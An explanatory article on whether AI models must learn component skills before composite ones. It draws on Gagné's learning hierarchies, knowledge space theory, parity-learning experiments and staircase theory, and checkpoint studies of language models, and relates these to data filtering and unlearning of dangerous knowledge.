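# Do AI Models Need One Concept to Learn Another? Prerequisites, Unlearning and Dangerous Knowledge

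## What does it mean for one concept to depend on another?

Long division includes subtraction as a step. To divide 312 by 8 on paper, a pupil sees that 8 goes into 31 three times, subtracts 24 from 31, brings down the 2 to make 72, and finds that 8 goes into 72 nine times. A pupil who cannot subtract 24 from 31 gets stuck halfway, so schools teach subtraction first. Educational psychologists call subtraction a prerequisite for long division, and they have studied prerequisites since the early 1960s. Researchers now ask whether language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also need to learn some concepts before others. Their interest is partly scientific and partly about AI safety, since developers would like a model to know medicine, for example, without knowing how to use it to do serious harm.

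The word "depends" covers at least four relations. One fact depends *logically* on others when they imply it. For example, if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. A task depends *compositionally* on other tasks when doing it consists of doing them, as long division consists of estimating, multiplying and subtracting. There is a *learning dependence* of B on A if training on A reduces the amount of training that B needs. Two abilities *share machinery* when the same internal parts of a model produce both, so that a change to one is likely to disturb the other. All four relations probably hold in long division, so it is a poor guide to cases where only some of them do.

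### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text. The loss is a number that measures how bad these predictions are, and after each batch of text the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The model can learn to subtract at this stage from text in which people subtract, even if nobody explains subtraction to it.

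Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand worked problems. This changes the weights too. In-context learning uses examples or information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Cases where the relations come apart

The "reversal curse" is a well-known example in language models of logical dependence without learning dependence. A model learns that A is B but then cannot answer "A" when asked what B is. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a model with a billion weights almost always failed on reversed facts after fine-tuning on only the forward versions.

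*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to overcome this problem. The training hid parts of each sentence and made the model fill them in. When the name at the start of the fact was sometimes hidden, an older fill-in-the-blank model correctly answered 86% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities. When that name was never hidden, accuracy fell to zero. Even the models that overcame the problem seem to have learned and stored a fact and its reverse separately, although one implies the other. The internal activity for a fact lay far from the activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps to other stored facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist.

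Conversely, learning dependence can exist without a logical connection. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that models learned natural language more efficiently after some training on artificial bracket languages, although nothing about English follows from the rules for balancing brackets. Beyond a certain amount, more bracket training did harm. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or deleting its duplicates. The models then reached the usual loss on a large collection of web text with 55% of the text. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to give the ones digit of a sum. The model learned this in 32% fewer steps when half of its training was on the tens digit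 instead, although the tens digit isn't needed to work out the ones digit.

Solving a school word problem often requires arithmetic and unit conversion, but learning those skills first helps a model only a little. Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laying the Foundation First?*, drilled models on the two skills and then tested them on whole problems. With Llama 2, a small model by present standards, the arithmetic drill raised accuracy on a hard set of problems from 13.60% to 13.76%. The drill helped more when the researchers went on to train the model on problems whose solutions wrote out the arithmetic in the drilled style. Accuracy then reached 28%, against 25% for the same training without the drill. So the skills made whole problems a little easier to learn, once further training had taught the model how to use them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes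 a general pattern in which models can handle each component of a task but still fail to combine them.

Shared machinery can also occur without the other kinds of dependence. Suppose a model learns that an invented woman directed a film and that she plays the cello. Neither fact implies the other or forms part of it, and learning one doesn't help the model learn the other. But in one of the two kinds of model that Coda-Forno and colleagues cured, facts about the same subject produced more similar internal activity than unrelated facts did. Similar activity is only indirect evidence of shared parts, but such overlap could make it hard to delete the fact about the film without damaging the one about the cello.

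### Strict and soft prerequisites

Learning dependence comes in two strengths. A strict prerequisite is a skill or concept without which a learner cannot acquire another at any training budget. A soft prerequisite makes the other cheaper to learn but is not indispensable. Write *n₁* for the training a learner needs to reach some fixed standard on B when it has A, and *n₀* for the training it needs when it lacks A. Then:

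- A is a soft prerequisite if *n₁* < *n₀* and *n₀* is finite.
- A is a strict prerequisite if *n₁* is finite and *n₀* is infinite.

Experiments alone cannot establish that a dependence is strict, because every experiment ends after a finite number of steps. If a model without A has not learned B after *N* steps, the experimenter knows only that *n₀* is greater than *N*. Establishing strictness would take another kind of argument, such as a proof that a given network architecture cannot learn B from the available data. An experiment can still refute strictness if even one model learns B without A.

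The reversal curse shows that a model can fail to learn something because of how it was trained, even when its design allows it to learn. Much of the earlier research treated the curse as a built-in limit of models that predict text from left to right. Ma and colleagues then changed the recipe for the fine-tuning data, and their model answered half of the reversed questions correctly. They also proved that even a one-layer version of the standard network design can avoid the curse.

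"Without A" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody taught A separately, or that the learner never had A at all. A pupil who starts with long division might pick up subtraction along the way. The teacher would then not need to teach subtraction first, even though everyone who can do long division can subtract. An experiment that leaves A out of the lessons tests only whether A must be taught separately. Testing whether the learner needs A at all is much harder, because the experimenter would have to keep A from forming while the learner learns B.

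For practical purposes, whether the dependence is strict or soft may matter less than how much harder B is to learn without A. If a model without A needs a million times as much training to learn B, a developer can treat the dependence as strict. If it needs only a tenth more, withholding A does little to stop the model from learning B.

### Learning hierarchies

The American psychologist Robert Gagné made prerequisites testable. In the early 1960s he was using a self-teaching program to show people how to write formulas for the sums of number series, and some did far better than others. To explain the difference, he looked for missing skills rather than differences in intelligence. As Gagné recounted in *Learning Hierarchies* (1968), he began with the final task and asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn it from verbal instructions alone. Then he asked the same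 of each answer, and identified nine subordinate skills. He tested seven learners, taught each of them the skills they lacked, and gave them directions for the final task with no practice. Six of the seven could do it.

Seven is a small number, and teaching people the missing skills shows that the skills help, but not that they are necessary. One of the nine skills was finding a number in a table from the letters of its row and column. Learners had to use such skills while learning, but Gagné stressed that the skills had no logical relation to number series.

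Gagné was not consistent about how strict the relation was. In a filmed lecture, he asked which missing skills would make it impossible to learn a new one, which is a test for strict prerequisites. For adding two-digit numbers, his answer was adding single digits and carrying. In the 1968 paper, he seems to describe soft prerequisites. He allowed that a learner might skip steps or bring in a skill from a quite different field, and he described a hierarchy as the order most likely to work for a whole group of learners.

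The strict version does make a checkable prediction, namely that nobody should pass the higher task and fail the lower one. Phillips, in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, explains that only this pattern contradicts a hierarchy, since passing the lower task and failing the higher may just mean poor teaching. Gagné's index of validity followed from it:

P = (passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher)

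A hierarchy needed a score of at least 0.90 on the index. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, tried the index on 111 children who took tests of whole-number addition, and both the expected order of skills and a random order passed. The random order passed because the index is high whenever most children can do both tasks. If 95 in 100 can, the index cannot fall below 0.95, whichever task is called the lower. Phillips still judged the general theory well supported. Bergan and Cancelli, in *A Structural Approach to the Validation of Hierarchical Training Sequences*, were more critical. They treated "the lower skill is necessary" and "the lower skill helps with the higher" as separate hypotheses that each needed its own test, and they knew of no adequately validated hierarchy in use in any training program. Their caution seems right, given that a random order could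 pass.

Inferring dependence from records of who can do what carries a similar risk. In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2024) inferred that programming builds on mathematics because jobs that require programming usually require mathematics, while the reverse holds less often. But the ratio of those two probabilities equals the ratio of how common the two skills are, so the asymmetry by itself shows only that more jobs require mathematics than programming. The researchers add statistical filters, and they warn that the direction of an inferred dependence does not reveal the process behind it.

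Gagné and a student also drew up a plausible hierarchy for teaching nine- and ten-year-olds to forecast the weather, but the children learned little from it. Gagné decided that he should have listed a forecaster's skills rather than a forecaster's knowledge, and from then on he restricted hierarchies to skills. His theory predicts no fixed order for learning facts, which make up much of the dangerous knowledge a developer might want to keep from a model.

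### Knowledge spaces

In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon, a mathematician, and Jean-Claude Falmagne, a cognitive scientist, gave prerequisites a mathematical form. In their knowledge space theory, a person's knowledge state is the set of problem types they have mastered, and the theory describes which sets can occur.

Take three skills: single-digit subtraction (*a*), subtraction with borrowing (*b*) and long division (*c*). Suppose *b* requires *a*, and *c* requires *b*. Three skills have 2³ = 8 possible subsets. A subset can occur only if it contains the prerequisites of everything in it, and that rules out four:

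- {*b*} and {*b*, *c*}, which lack *a*
- {*a*, *c*}, which lacks *b*
- {*c*}, which lacks both

The other four can occur: the empty set, {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. A pupil who learns the three skills one at a time must therefore learn *a* first, then *b*, then *c*.

The skills in real subjects are less strictly ordered than a single chain. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes ten problem types from beginning algebra with 34 possible states. A strict chain of ten would allow 11, and ten unconnected skills would allow 1,024. The theory also allows more than one route to a skill. In the paper's example, students learn to graph a line from its equation either by graphing integer functions first, or by first multiplying binomials and simplifying quotients with exponents. Both routes include plotting a point, so that skill is indispensable, but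 students can skip graphing integer functions by taking the other route. Withholding one skill therefore prevents a learner from reaching another only if every route to the second includes the first.

Teaching software built on the theory has had millions of users. When it rated a student ready for a new problem type, the student learned it about 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the software identifies students who are ready, but weaker evidence that the prerequisites are strict. Testing that would require looking at students who tried a problem type without its prerequisites. Some of the structure may only reflect the order in which schools teach the topics. In the ten-item example, every state that contains integer addition also contains equivalent fractions, decimal multiplication or both, though adding integers doesn't seem to require either.

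### Removing knowledge and leaving it out

A developer who wants a model to lack some body of knowledge can use data filtering or unlearning. In data filtering, the developer leaves the chosen material out of the training text. In unlearning, the developer changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. The knowledge to remove is called the forget domain, and the knowledge to keep is called the retain domain.

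Dependence between the two domains can undermine either plan, in ways that vary with the relation. If the retain domain logically implies the forget domain, a model that reasons well may be able to work out what the developer removed. If a dangerous skill is composed of harmless ones, the model keeps the harmless skills and still has the dangerous one if it can combine them. With learning dependence, the knowledge the developer keeps may let the model relearn the missing knowledge with little training. If the two domains share machinery (researchers call the degree of sharing entanglement), removing one damages the other.

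Medicine has many cases in which useful knowledge and dangerous knowledge are the same. A nurse who learns the highest safe dose of a painkiller from a model also learns where an overdose begins, so no filter can remove one and keep the other. Most dangerous knowledge is presumably less closely tied to ordinary knowledge. The practical question is how closely the two are tied, and whether a developer can withhold dangerous knowledge that depends on ordinary knowledge without withholding the ordinary knowledge too.

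## Can a small network learn a whole task without being taught its parts?

Ordinary text mixes many skills, so it is hard to keep a language model from learning one skill while it learns another. Researchers therefore invent tasks for small networks. They choose the parts of each task and the rule that combines them, so they can leave the parts out of the training data entirely. Much of this work uses a puzzle called parity.

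### The parity puzzle

In a parity task, the learner sees a row of random bits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. The learner isn't told which positions count and has to find the rule from many rows given with their answers. Suppose there are eight bits, and positions 2, 3 and 7 count. In the row 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, those positions hold 1, 1 and 0, which is two ones, so the answer is "even".

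Parity is hard to learn from examples because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a random one. A learner that has found positions 2 and 3 but not 7 is right only half the time, because the bit at position 7 is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. A learner that has found none of the three positions is also right half the time, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a guess is getting closer.

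*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that works from noisy averages over many examples, as ordinary network training roughly does. To find *k* positions among *n* bits, such a learner needs on the order of *nᵏ* averages. With 30 bits, *nᵏ* is 27,000 for three positions and 810,000 for four, and each further position multiplies it by 30.

Networks can still learn a whole parity without being taught its parts when the parity is small. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four positions among 10, 20 or 30 bits, and every kind could learn them. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that the networks were making gradual progress before the drop, not searching blindly until they got lucky. Some quantities inside the networks improved steadily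 while the error stayed flat. A blind search would also sometimes succeed early, and no network did so in a million trials.

Large parities seem to be out of practical reach for standard networks. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of units between input and output. They proved that a common form of training makes almost no progress on a large parity unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the size of the network, grows exponentially with the number of positions. Such a network needs only one more unit than there are positions to compute the parity, but training fails to find the right weights.

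If the data contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, a textbook procedure for solving linear equations, quickly recovers the positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. So parity is hard to learn with the method researchers use to train neural networks, but not with every method.

### A large parity built from small ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, turned parity into a test of whether a network needs to learn parts before a whole. They wanted to know when a developer can train a narrow system on narrow data alone. Their task has the long name "compositional multitask sparse parity", but its construction is simple:

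1. Each input consists of a few control bits followed by a longer row of task bits.
2. Each control bit stands for one small parity task, which has its own positions among the task bits. No two tasks share a position.
3. If exactly one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of that task's positions. This is an atomic task.
4. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all their positions taken together. This is a composite task.

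For example, an input might have two control bits and the six task bits 1 0 1 1 1 0. The first task might use positions 2 and 5, and the second positions 1 and 6.

| Control bits | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 1 | odd |
| 0 1 | 1, 6 | 1, 0 | odd |
| 1 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | even |

The third answer follows from the first two, because two odd numbers add up to an even one. A network that can do both atomic tasks therefore only needs to combine those skills to do the composite task.

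The main experiment used 64 task bits and four atomic tasks of four bits each, so the composite task was a parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from different random starting weights, on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite. They trained another 40 on the composite alone. In the first group, 27 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

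The second group failed even though it had five times as many composite examples as the networks with mixed data, for which only 400 million of 2 billion examples were composite. Its data didn't help the networks learn the first step. A network that learned one of the four-bit parities would still score at chance on the composite task, because the answer also depends on the other 12 bits. Training therefore doesn't reward a network for learning the parts unless the data includes atomic examples, and the networks with mixed data learned the atomic tasks first.

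Some counting conveys the size of the search. There are

C(64, 16) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴

ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only

C(64, 4) = 635,376

ways to choose four. Four separate searches for four positions cover about 2.5 million possibilities, which is roughly 190 million times fewer than one search for 16. These numbers illustrate the difference in scale, but they are not a bound on training. Networks do not try sets of positions one by one, and Gaussian elimination would find all 16 without searching through the sets at all.

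### Does the network build the whole from the parts?

The natural explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second takes the parity of the results, so the network only has to solve several four-bit problems instead of one 16-bit problem. If so, a second hidden layer should help, and it did. Networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each learned the composite in 27 of 40 runs, compared with 19 of 40 for networks with one layer of 128 units.

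The deeper networks also had more weights, so Michaud and colleagues tried a single hidden layer of 361 units, which gave about the same number of weights. Those networks succeeded in only 16 of 40 runs. With 40 runs in each group, a gap of 27 to 19 successes could be partly luck. But the networks with two hidden layers also learned much faster than either kind with one, which makes the advantage of depth more convincing.

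Networks with a single hidden layer don't fit this explanation. They have no later layer in which to combine the small parities, yet with the atomic tasks they learned the composite far better than deeper networks did without them. The researchers concluded that broad training must have some benefit besides letting later layers reuse the results of earlier ones, but they did not identify it. Perhaps the atomic tasks draw the network's weights towards the 16 positions that matter, which would help even if the network never reused the small parities.

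### Staircases and leaps

Mathematicians have a theory of why intermediate steps help so much. They start by writing each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that the parity of several bits is their product. For example, the parity of the first three bits is x₁x₂x₃. Any function of the bits is then a weighted sum of such products.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, noticed that networks find some sums far easier to learn than a single product that the sum contains. A function has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more variables in it, the function also contains that product with one of the variables removed. (The formal definition also limits how large or small the weights can be.) Compare:

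- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has a staircase
- x₁x₂x₃, which lacks one

The researchers trained the same network, with the same settings, on the ten-variable versions of these functions, using 30-bit inputs. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no useful progress on the lone product. It learned the staircase's products in order of length, shortest first. The term x₁ affects the answer on its own, so the network learns it easily. Once the network responds to x₁, it has to find only one more variable to learn x₁x₂, and so on up to the tenth.

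*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) allows less regular staircases. The products only need to have an order in which each one adds at most one variable that no earlier product contained. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets this condition because the single terms introduce all four variables before the long product. The paper proves that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a network with one hidden layer to learn a function from a number of examples proportional to the length of the input. The proof does not rule out that a network given more examples could learn a function without a staircase.

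The next question is how much more it would need. The same three mathematicians proposed an answer in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), based on a quantity they call the leap. Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the sets of variables in the function's products. For any order of the products, count the new variables that each one adds, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value this can take over all possible orders:

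Leap = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

They conjecture that ordinary training on inputs of *d* bits takes about *d* steps if the leap is 1 or 2, and about *d*^(Leap − 1) steps if it is larger. The last column below gives the number of steps for *d* = 100, ignoring constant factors.

| Function | New variables added by each product | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
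| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Because it includes one intermediate product, the function in the second row takes about 10,000 times fewer steps to learn than the one in the third. The reduction grows with the size of the task. For a product of eight variables, the conjecture gives 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, steps. Adding the product of the first four variables reduces this to a million.

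Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, for a class of functions whose inputs are drawn from a bell curve, and with some technical restrictions on the training. They also tested a network on inputs of *d* = 100 ordinary bits, using a function whose products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the products in that order, and its error stayed flat before each one and then fell. The first product took about *d* steps and the last took about *d*⁴, as the conjecture predicts for a leap of five.

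The parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues roughly fits this picture. A product of 16 variables on its own has a leap of 16. Adding the four atomic products lowers the leap to four, because together they introduce all 16 variables, four at a time. The fit is only rough because the theory concerns a single function that adds up all its products, whereas the control bits select one product at a time. The theory also assumes that the relevant variables are a small fraction of the input, and 16 out of 64 is not very small. Still, it explains why a network that needs a few hundred million examples with the intermediate tasks could need more than anyone could supply without them.

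### The domino effect

If a network builds a whole from its parts, it should start to make progress on the whole when it finishes learning the parts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a small network trained on three parities of a 32-bit input: positions 1 and 2, positions 3 and 4, and all four positions together. The network began to learn the third task just as it reached perfect accuracy on the other two, which the researchers call the domino effect.

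The order alone is weak evidence, because a four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit one and the network might have learned it last anyway. As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of positions 5 to 8, which is equally hard in isolation but shares nothing with the other two tasks. The network took much longer to learn it. This is good evidence that the network made some use of the two small parities when it learned the original four-bit one.

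A network can also learn tasks one after another when neither depends on the other. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long. The researchers explain this by competition between the tasks. With commonly used training methods, they argue, the common task largely determines how the weights change until the network has mastered it, and then the rare task does.

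So an observer who knows only that a network learned A before B cannot tell whether B depends on A. The same problem came up with job skills. In principle, a researcher might use the timing of many skills to infer which depend on which, but Liu and colleagues call that an extremely challenging problem. They solved only the forward version, predicting the timing from known dependencies.

### When the whole comes first

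Frequency can even reverse the order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on pairs of tasks they call parents and children, where each child contains its parent as a part. A parent task asks for the parity of two bits. Its child takes the parent's answer and the parity of two other bits, and the correct output is 0 if both values are 1, and 1 otherwise.

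When the child tasks were only slightly more common than the parents (1.1 times), the networks never learned a child before its parent in 96 cases. At twice the frequency, the child came first in 7 of the 96, and at five times in 73. Minniti and colleagues summarise the competition in a formula. The time to learn a computation is roughly proportional to

(difficulty, given what the network can already do) / (how often the data require it)

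Learning the parent lowers the numerator of the child's fraction. If the child is common enough, the denominator outweighs this reduction, and the network learns the child directly.

In a deeper hierarchy, the researchers estimated that each additional level increased learning time by only about 14%, after adjusting for frequency. They describe this as a mild slowdown that does not support a strict prerequisite. In the 73 cases, the networks could do the child task before the parent task, which refutes the claim that a network must be able to do the parent task first. But these cases don't show that a network can do without the parent's computation. A correct answer to the child task depends on the parity of the parent's two bits, so the network must have captured that parity somehow, even if it could not yet output it when given the parent task.

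The dependence was weak here but strong in the 16-bit parity because these tasks were smaller, with only four bits in a child, and because their combining rule lets partial knowledge improve predictions. Knowing one of the child's two inputs reduces the network's uncertainty about the output from 0.81 bits to 0.5, so training can reinforce partial progress. With parity, predictions don't improve until the network has every piece.

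### A matter of cost

The 40 failures in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues show only that learning the composite task alone takes more than 2 billion examples in that setting. The leap theory suggests that the number needed is enormous but finite. The atomic tasks would then be soft prerequisites, though extremely valuable ones.

How hard parity is to learn also depends heavily on the network. The French telecoms company Orange and the university Télécom Paris designed one built on multiplication, which suits parity because parity is a product. Orange's *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, which appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that this network learns very large parities efficiently, without being taught smaller ones first, if most of the input bits are inactive. Shoshani and Shamir point out that any result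 showing parity is hard to learn must apply to a particular kind of network and training, since a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity.

Room for intermediate work also matters. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), one model trained on parities of gradually increasing size and had to answer at once. It did worse and worse as the parities grew. A second model had the same sequence of lessons but could take more intermediate steps as the parities grew, and it stayed almost perfect through all 20 stages. A third model, which went straight to the full problem and had to answer at once, never rose above chance. Easier lessons alone were therefore not enough, and the model also needed somewhere to put partial results. The second hidden layer in Michaud and colleagues' network may have served the same purpose.

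Theoretical work on reasoning in language models supports the same conclusion. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes a model trained by trial and error, with feedback only on whether its final answer is right. If partly correct reasoning raises the model's chance of success, the number of training rounds grows at most with the square of the number of steps in the problem. Otherwise, the model may still learn, but the time required can grow exponentially. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that when trial-and-error training starts with shorter pieces of a problem, the model needs some initial chance of solving a short piece, which is an exponentially weaker requirement than some chance of solving the whole problem.

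It is unclear how many real skills resemble parity. For most, partial success seems to earn at least some credit, and a model that predicts text lowers its loss a little with every word it predicts better. The arithmetic drill hardly helped Llama 2 with word problems, a result very far from 27 against 0. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether equally strong effects occur in real-world tasks. They also point out that developers in many fields successfully train specialised systems on data from their field alone. A self-driving car, for example, can learn to drive without the broad collection of text that a language model needs.

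## Do language models learn component skills before composite ones?

Language models usually learn component skills first on simple tasks, such as forming a plural and capitalising it, but there are too many exceptions for a strict rule. The most detailed evidence comes from models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during pretraining. Researchers can test each checkpoint to tell roughly when a skill appeared. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, all much smaller than today's leading models. They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn skills in a consistent order, with component skills before composite ones, even though developers don't arrange the training text as a course of lessons.

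### Timing 91 tasks

Emmy Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string of letters, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each composite task chains simple ones together, such as putting "run" into its "-ing" form and then into capitals to get "RUNNING". The researchers therefore knew the components of every composite task, but they stress that this breakdown describes how they built the tasks and not how a model does them.

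Each model saw some worked examples in its prompt and had to produce exactly the right answer. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main analysis. They then tested three hypotheses:

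1. A component emerges no later than any composite that contains it.
2. Different models acquire the tasks in a similar order.
3. Tasks that produce similar activity inside a model also have similar learning curves.

The first hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds because "no later" includes ties. With only 20 checkpoints, a model can learn two skills billions of tokens apart and still show both for the first time at the same checkpoint.

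### How similar the order is

To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models. The lowest, 0.64, was between the smallest model and the largest, which also came from different families. Two models of the same size, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with an emphasis on code, reached 0.87. Copying and easy pronoun questions came first in every family. Changing case came next, then plurals and verb endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long series of harder tasks.

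The agreement depends heavily on how the researchers define emergence. They also tried a relative definition, in which a task emerges when a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score on that task. The table gives the results for 36 pairs of models.

| A task has emerged when accuracy first reaches | Average correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
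| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Emmy Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model that never gets beyond 10% on a task would reach half of its best score at 5%, which hardly counts as having the skill. This is reasonable, but fixed thresholds depend on both when a model learns a task and how well it eventually does it. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises steadily over the same 100 billion tokens, to 100% on one and 81% on the other. The first task passes 80% after 80 billion tokens and the second after about 99 billion, but by the relative definition they emerge at the same time.

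The researchers also ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that fail the same hard tasks therefore have matching ranks for those tasks. So the figure of 0.81 probably reflects similarity in which tasks the models failed as well as in the order in which they learned the others.

To test the third hypothesis, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly, which gave one list of numbers per task. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of the tasks with the most similar lists. The predicted curves had roughly the right shape, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match), but the predicted accuracy was typically off by about 11 percentage points. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the error rose to about 24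 points, though the shapes often matched almost as well. The component tasks were thus fairly useful for predicting when a composite task would improve, but much less useful for predicting how good the model would get at it. The method also needs correct answers to average over, so it can't forecast a skill that a model doesn't yet have.

### When the composite came first

Of 76 composite cases, 54 fitted the first hypothesis. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. If each component were a strict prerequisite, and the tests measured the components perfectly, none of these exceptions would occur. Components tend to emerge before composites, with exceptions in 29% of cases.

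The inversions don't show that the models did without the components, however. Some composite tasks have shortcuts:

| Composite task | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the word, then take the last letter | Afghanistan → A | Take the first letter of the original word |
| Translate into Spanish, then take the first letter | hello → h | Take the first letter of the English word |

The first shortcut always works, so a model can master that composite skill without reversing a word. The second works whenever the two words begin with the same letter, as "hello" and "hola" do.

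A component can also be harder in its own test than inside the composite. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involve giving a first letter. The example of the simple version uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", with the answer "t", while the composite versions use single words. A model might well learn to find the first letter of a word before that of a sentence.

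A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused the tasks with their own models and kept those on which at least one model reached 80%. The 17 tasks they kept include "change to capitals, then take the first letter" and "reverse the word, then take the last letter", but not "take the first letter" or "reverse the word".

Chance probably accounts for some inversions too. Several of the simple tests have only 10 or 20 questions, and a single lucky checkpoint is enough to count as emergence. The inversions refute the claim that a model must pass a separate test of each component before it can do the composite. They leave open whether the model needs the component's computation internally, as did the earlier results in which small networks learned "child" tasks before their "parents".

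### Why order does not show dependence

The 54 cases that fit the hypothesis are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model might learn a composite task later even if it didn't need the components first. As with parity, the composite task is usually harder than its components. It is often rarer in the training text too, as "RUNNING" is rarer than "running".

One of the parity experiments addressed this problem with a control task that was equally hard but shared nothing with the components. A similar test for language models would compare "pluralise, then capitalise" with an equally hard and equally common task that involves neither step. The implicit curriculum study has no such comparison, and its composites are narrow, since all 38 chains end by changing case, reversing letters or picking out a single letter.

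The underlying distinction is between observing a difference and producing it. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) states it formally for small artificial languages. Let *D* be a model's training data, *M* its performance, and *𝒫* some property of the data, such as containing many examples of one skill. There are then two quantities to compare:

- P(*M* | *D* ∈ *𝒫*), the performance of models whose data happen to have the property
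- P(*M* | do(*D* ∈ *𝒫*)), the performance of models whose data the researcher has altered to have it

Models can learn two skills together without one helping the other, because training data that teaches the first skill may be unusual in other ways. Suppose models that form plurals early also capitalise plurals early. The first skill may help with the second, or those models may have read more English. To find out, a researcher has to change how much practice a model gets with forming plurals, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model learns to capitalise them at a different time.

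### Skill-it: measuring dependence by training

*Skill-it!*, the 2023 paper in which adding practice on the tens digit sped up learning of the ones digit, uses this kind of test to define a skill order. Mayee Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B examples can learn B with no more total data than it needs when trained on B examples alone. An "ordered skill set" is a group of skills with some, but not all, of the possible arrows between them.

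This test is demanding because half of the mixture isn't about B. An arrow means that an example of A helps the model learn B at least as much as another example of B would. Suppose practice on A reduces the number of B examples a model needs from 1,000 to 800. A is then a soft prerequisite, but there is no arrow, because the equal mixture requires 800 examples of each, or 1,600 in total, compared with 1,000 when training on B alone.

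Many intuitive groupings of data fail to give an ordered skill set:

| Collection | How the researchers grouped it | Share of possible arrows found |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts | source of the text | 3.9% |
| Natural Instructions, a large set of language tasks | category of task | 42.7% |

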